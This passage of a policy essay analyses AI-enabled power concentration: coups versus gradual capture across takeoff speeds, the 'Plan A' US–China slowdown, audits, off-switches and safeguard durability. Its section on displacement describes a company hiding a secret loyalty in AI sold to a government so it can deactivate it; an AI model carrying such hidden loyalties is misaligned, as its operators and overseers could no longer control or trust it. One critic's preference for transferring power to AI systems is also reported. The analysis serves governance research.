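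For the typical participant, the most informative question was only 5% (in the worried group) or 10% (among the sceptics) as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Six questions were uninformative for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Each group's highest-ranked question with an answer by 2030 was whether experts it trusted would change their minds.

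If the total risk of power concentration were exactly the same at every takeoff speed, takeoff speed would score zero on this measure, even though the choice between A and B depends on it. A funder who ranked research questions this way would therefore drop one whose answer could reduce that risk by 4 points.

Mandatory testing could still be useful despite its low score. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that most participants seem to have considered what they would learn about the world from an event as well as what the event would cause. A testing law might reduce risk but pass only because AI had become alarming, and the two effects on a forecast could cancel out. Anyone who commissions forecasts of power concentration should therefore ask for the risk from each route in fast and slow takeoffs, and ask separately how much a particular measure would reduce it.

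### Displacement between companies and governments

Measures against one actor can strengthen another. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave the example of audits for secret loyalties. A well-intentioned company might hide a loyalty in the AI it sells to the government, so that it could deactivate the AI if officials tried to use it to seize power. Audits would make company coups harder but would also remove this check on the government. Government oversight of AI companies could likewise empower officials, and Hadshar worries that such measures are just "shifting probability mass around".

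Displacement from one actor to another is different from substitution across takeoff speeds. A company's coup and an official's coup are both sudden routes, and oversight could shift risk from one to the other without changing how fast AI improves. A slower takeoff might still reduce the risk of both. Audits might also work with little displacement even if takeoff speed made no difference to the total risk. Evidence of displacement between actors is therefore not evidence of substitution across takeoff speeds, or the reverse.

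Displacement wouldn't have to be very strong to cancel the benefit of oversight. If oversight halved the 8 points of risk that nonplus attributes to company leaders, an increase of about a third in the risk from heads of government would leave the total unchanged.

Hadshar's example is a weak reason to avoid audits, though, because a secret loyalty is a dangerous check. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its leaders want to stop a coup or stage one. The Forethought report on coups suggests building a remote off-switch into autonomous weapons, which people could use without relying on the AI's training. A company, a court and a legislature could openly share control of the switch. The report also recommends contracts that let both companies and governments veto particularly dangerous projects, and it recommends that companies share information with legislators from all major parties,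 so that oversight doesn't empower only the executive.

None of this removes the problem entirely, because whoever controls the off-switch could disarm the country. Hadshar compares the task to writing the US Constitution, where every check needed another check until the drafters decided the system was balanced enough.

### What a slowdown would need

Deliberate slowdowns became a serious political question in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 people working at leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a plan for one, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The Trump administration has rejected a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

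The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, sets out a particularly detailed proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the slowdown would still feel extremely fast. The economy could double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37. He and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

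If gradual capture replaces coups in slow takeoffs, we should expect it under Plan A's delay, because governments would spend years learning to do without most people's work. Plan A would therefore also require companies to publish how they train their models, which should make hidden biases easier to find and help competitors in many countries catch up. It would pay a citizens' dividend to people who lost their jobs.

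Publishing research would address much of what goes wrong in the Apex story, but the dividend does less for people's political power because the government could stop paying it. A slowdown would also need to give people some power that doesn't depend on their jobs. This might include a legal claim to income from AI that no single government could easily cancel, and courts and election authorities with good AI of their own.

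Someone also has to decide what the slowdown prohibits. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Plan A describes in detail how countries would monitor and destroy each other's computing power, but gives no procedure for settling disputes short of that. One commenter objects more broadly that any plan that spreads power has a close variant that concentrates it in the hands of the people carrying out the plan, who would rationally prefer the variant. For example, governments could adopt Plan A but drop its protections against AI companies storing users' conversations. Kokotajlo replies that a consortium of governments would be much less bad than a single dictator, and that the same objection applies to the alternatives. He is probably right about both, but if the member governments no longer needed to listen to their citizens, the consortium could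 still be a form of gradual capture.

How governments run a slowdown may matter more than how long it lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-executed ten-year slowdown, 50% with a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20% with none. These are guesses by someone who helped write the plan, and they mainly reflect the risk of AI takeover. The post also estimates that publishing all training code would make 90% of safety-relevant information public but let secret projects use 38% of all progress. Keeping auditors in near-total isolation would reduce that share to 7%, but outsiders would then learn almost nothing.

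Another of the plan's authors estimates a 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. That could be worse than never slowing down, because the world would by then have many more chips and a new race would go faster. It would also combine the dangers of both speeds, since armies and ministries might already have automated when one project pulled ahead. Suppose a lasting slowdown leads to the illustrative slow world, with a total risk of 25%. A slowdown that collapses halfway carries half of that world's gradual risk, or 10%, plus the fast world's full sudden risk of 25%, for a total of 35%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average risk is 30%, the same as in the fast world. Plan A tries to prevent this by having the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where neither could easily defend them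 and both would destroy them if the deal failed.

Some critics doubt that any slowdown would last long. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, the pseudonymous Anima Labs contributor antra expects someone to defect within three or four years, because even secret use of AI brings power, and expects professional politicians to take over the regulations for their own ends. These are good reasons to design a slowdown that can fail safely. But antra prefers a fast transfer of power to AI systems or AI–human hybrids, which many people worried about power concentration would consider part of the danger.

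A government could also slow AI progress by merging all the AI companies into one project. CFG's scenario set *Advanced AI possible futures* treats the speed of progress and the centralisation of development as separate variables, and a merger would change both. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall because of the risk of power concentration. A slowdown that leaves several independent developers is therefore the better way to reduce that risk, if governments can enforce it.

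### Measures against several routes

Hadshar prefers cross-cutting measures partly because she suspects that by the time anyone attempted a coup, the world would often have changed so much that defences designed for today's institutions no longer mattered. Better tools for understanding events might stay useful through those changes.

Such measures are candidates for measure C, but they have to work fairly well against both routes. In the illustrative example, C beats A only if it cuts the risk from each route by at least 22%. A measure that cut sudden risk by 25% but gradual risk by only 10% would lower risk by 5 points on average, less than A would.

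Several of the proposals may work better against one route than the other. For instance, Hadshar is enthusiastic about training government AI to follow the law. This could stop a president from using robots to arrest the legislature. But elected leaders who dismantle democracy often change the law first, and law-abiding AI would then enforce the new rules. Better AI for legislatures may also do more against coups than against gradual capture. Courts and investigative journalists may be more useful against gradual capture, if they remain independent.

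Tools for public understanding are more likely to help against both routes, but they could backfire. Hadshar points out that software that helps citizens coordinate would also help plotters. If most people got their fact-checking from the same few companies that supplied everything else, the tools could spread those companies' biases. Publicity can also turn the subject into a partisan fight. Hadshar originally wrote her 80,000 Hours profile about AI-enabled coups and broadened it partly because she thought a less "spicy" framing would make it easier to build a wide coalition.

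The Forethought researchers warn that the risk of a coup is very high if only one actor has a dangerous AI capability, but that releasing it to everyone could help terrorists and hostile states. They recommend sharing it with several trusted parties, including auditors and more than one branch of government, and letting them monitor how it is used. Hacking tools, for example, should go first to the people who protect critical systems.

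Governments also need AI for their own work. Hadshar expects that without it they would fall behind companies, which could then get whatever they wanted. Courts and legislatures would need comparable systems at the same time as ministries, preferably with each choosing its own supplier, to keep that AI from strengthening only the executive.

These safeguards are useful only if they last long enough. The Forethought report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of them, though no single party could remove others, such as technically enforced terms of service. If a safeguard had a 5% chance of being repealed each year, it would have about a 40% chance of being repealed during a ten-year takeoff. Safeguards for a slow takeoff therefore need to be much harder to repeal than those for a takeoff that lasts a few months.
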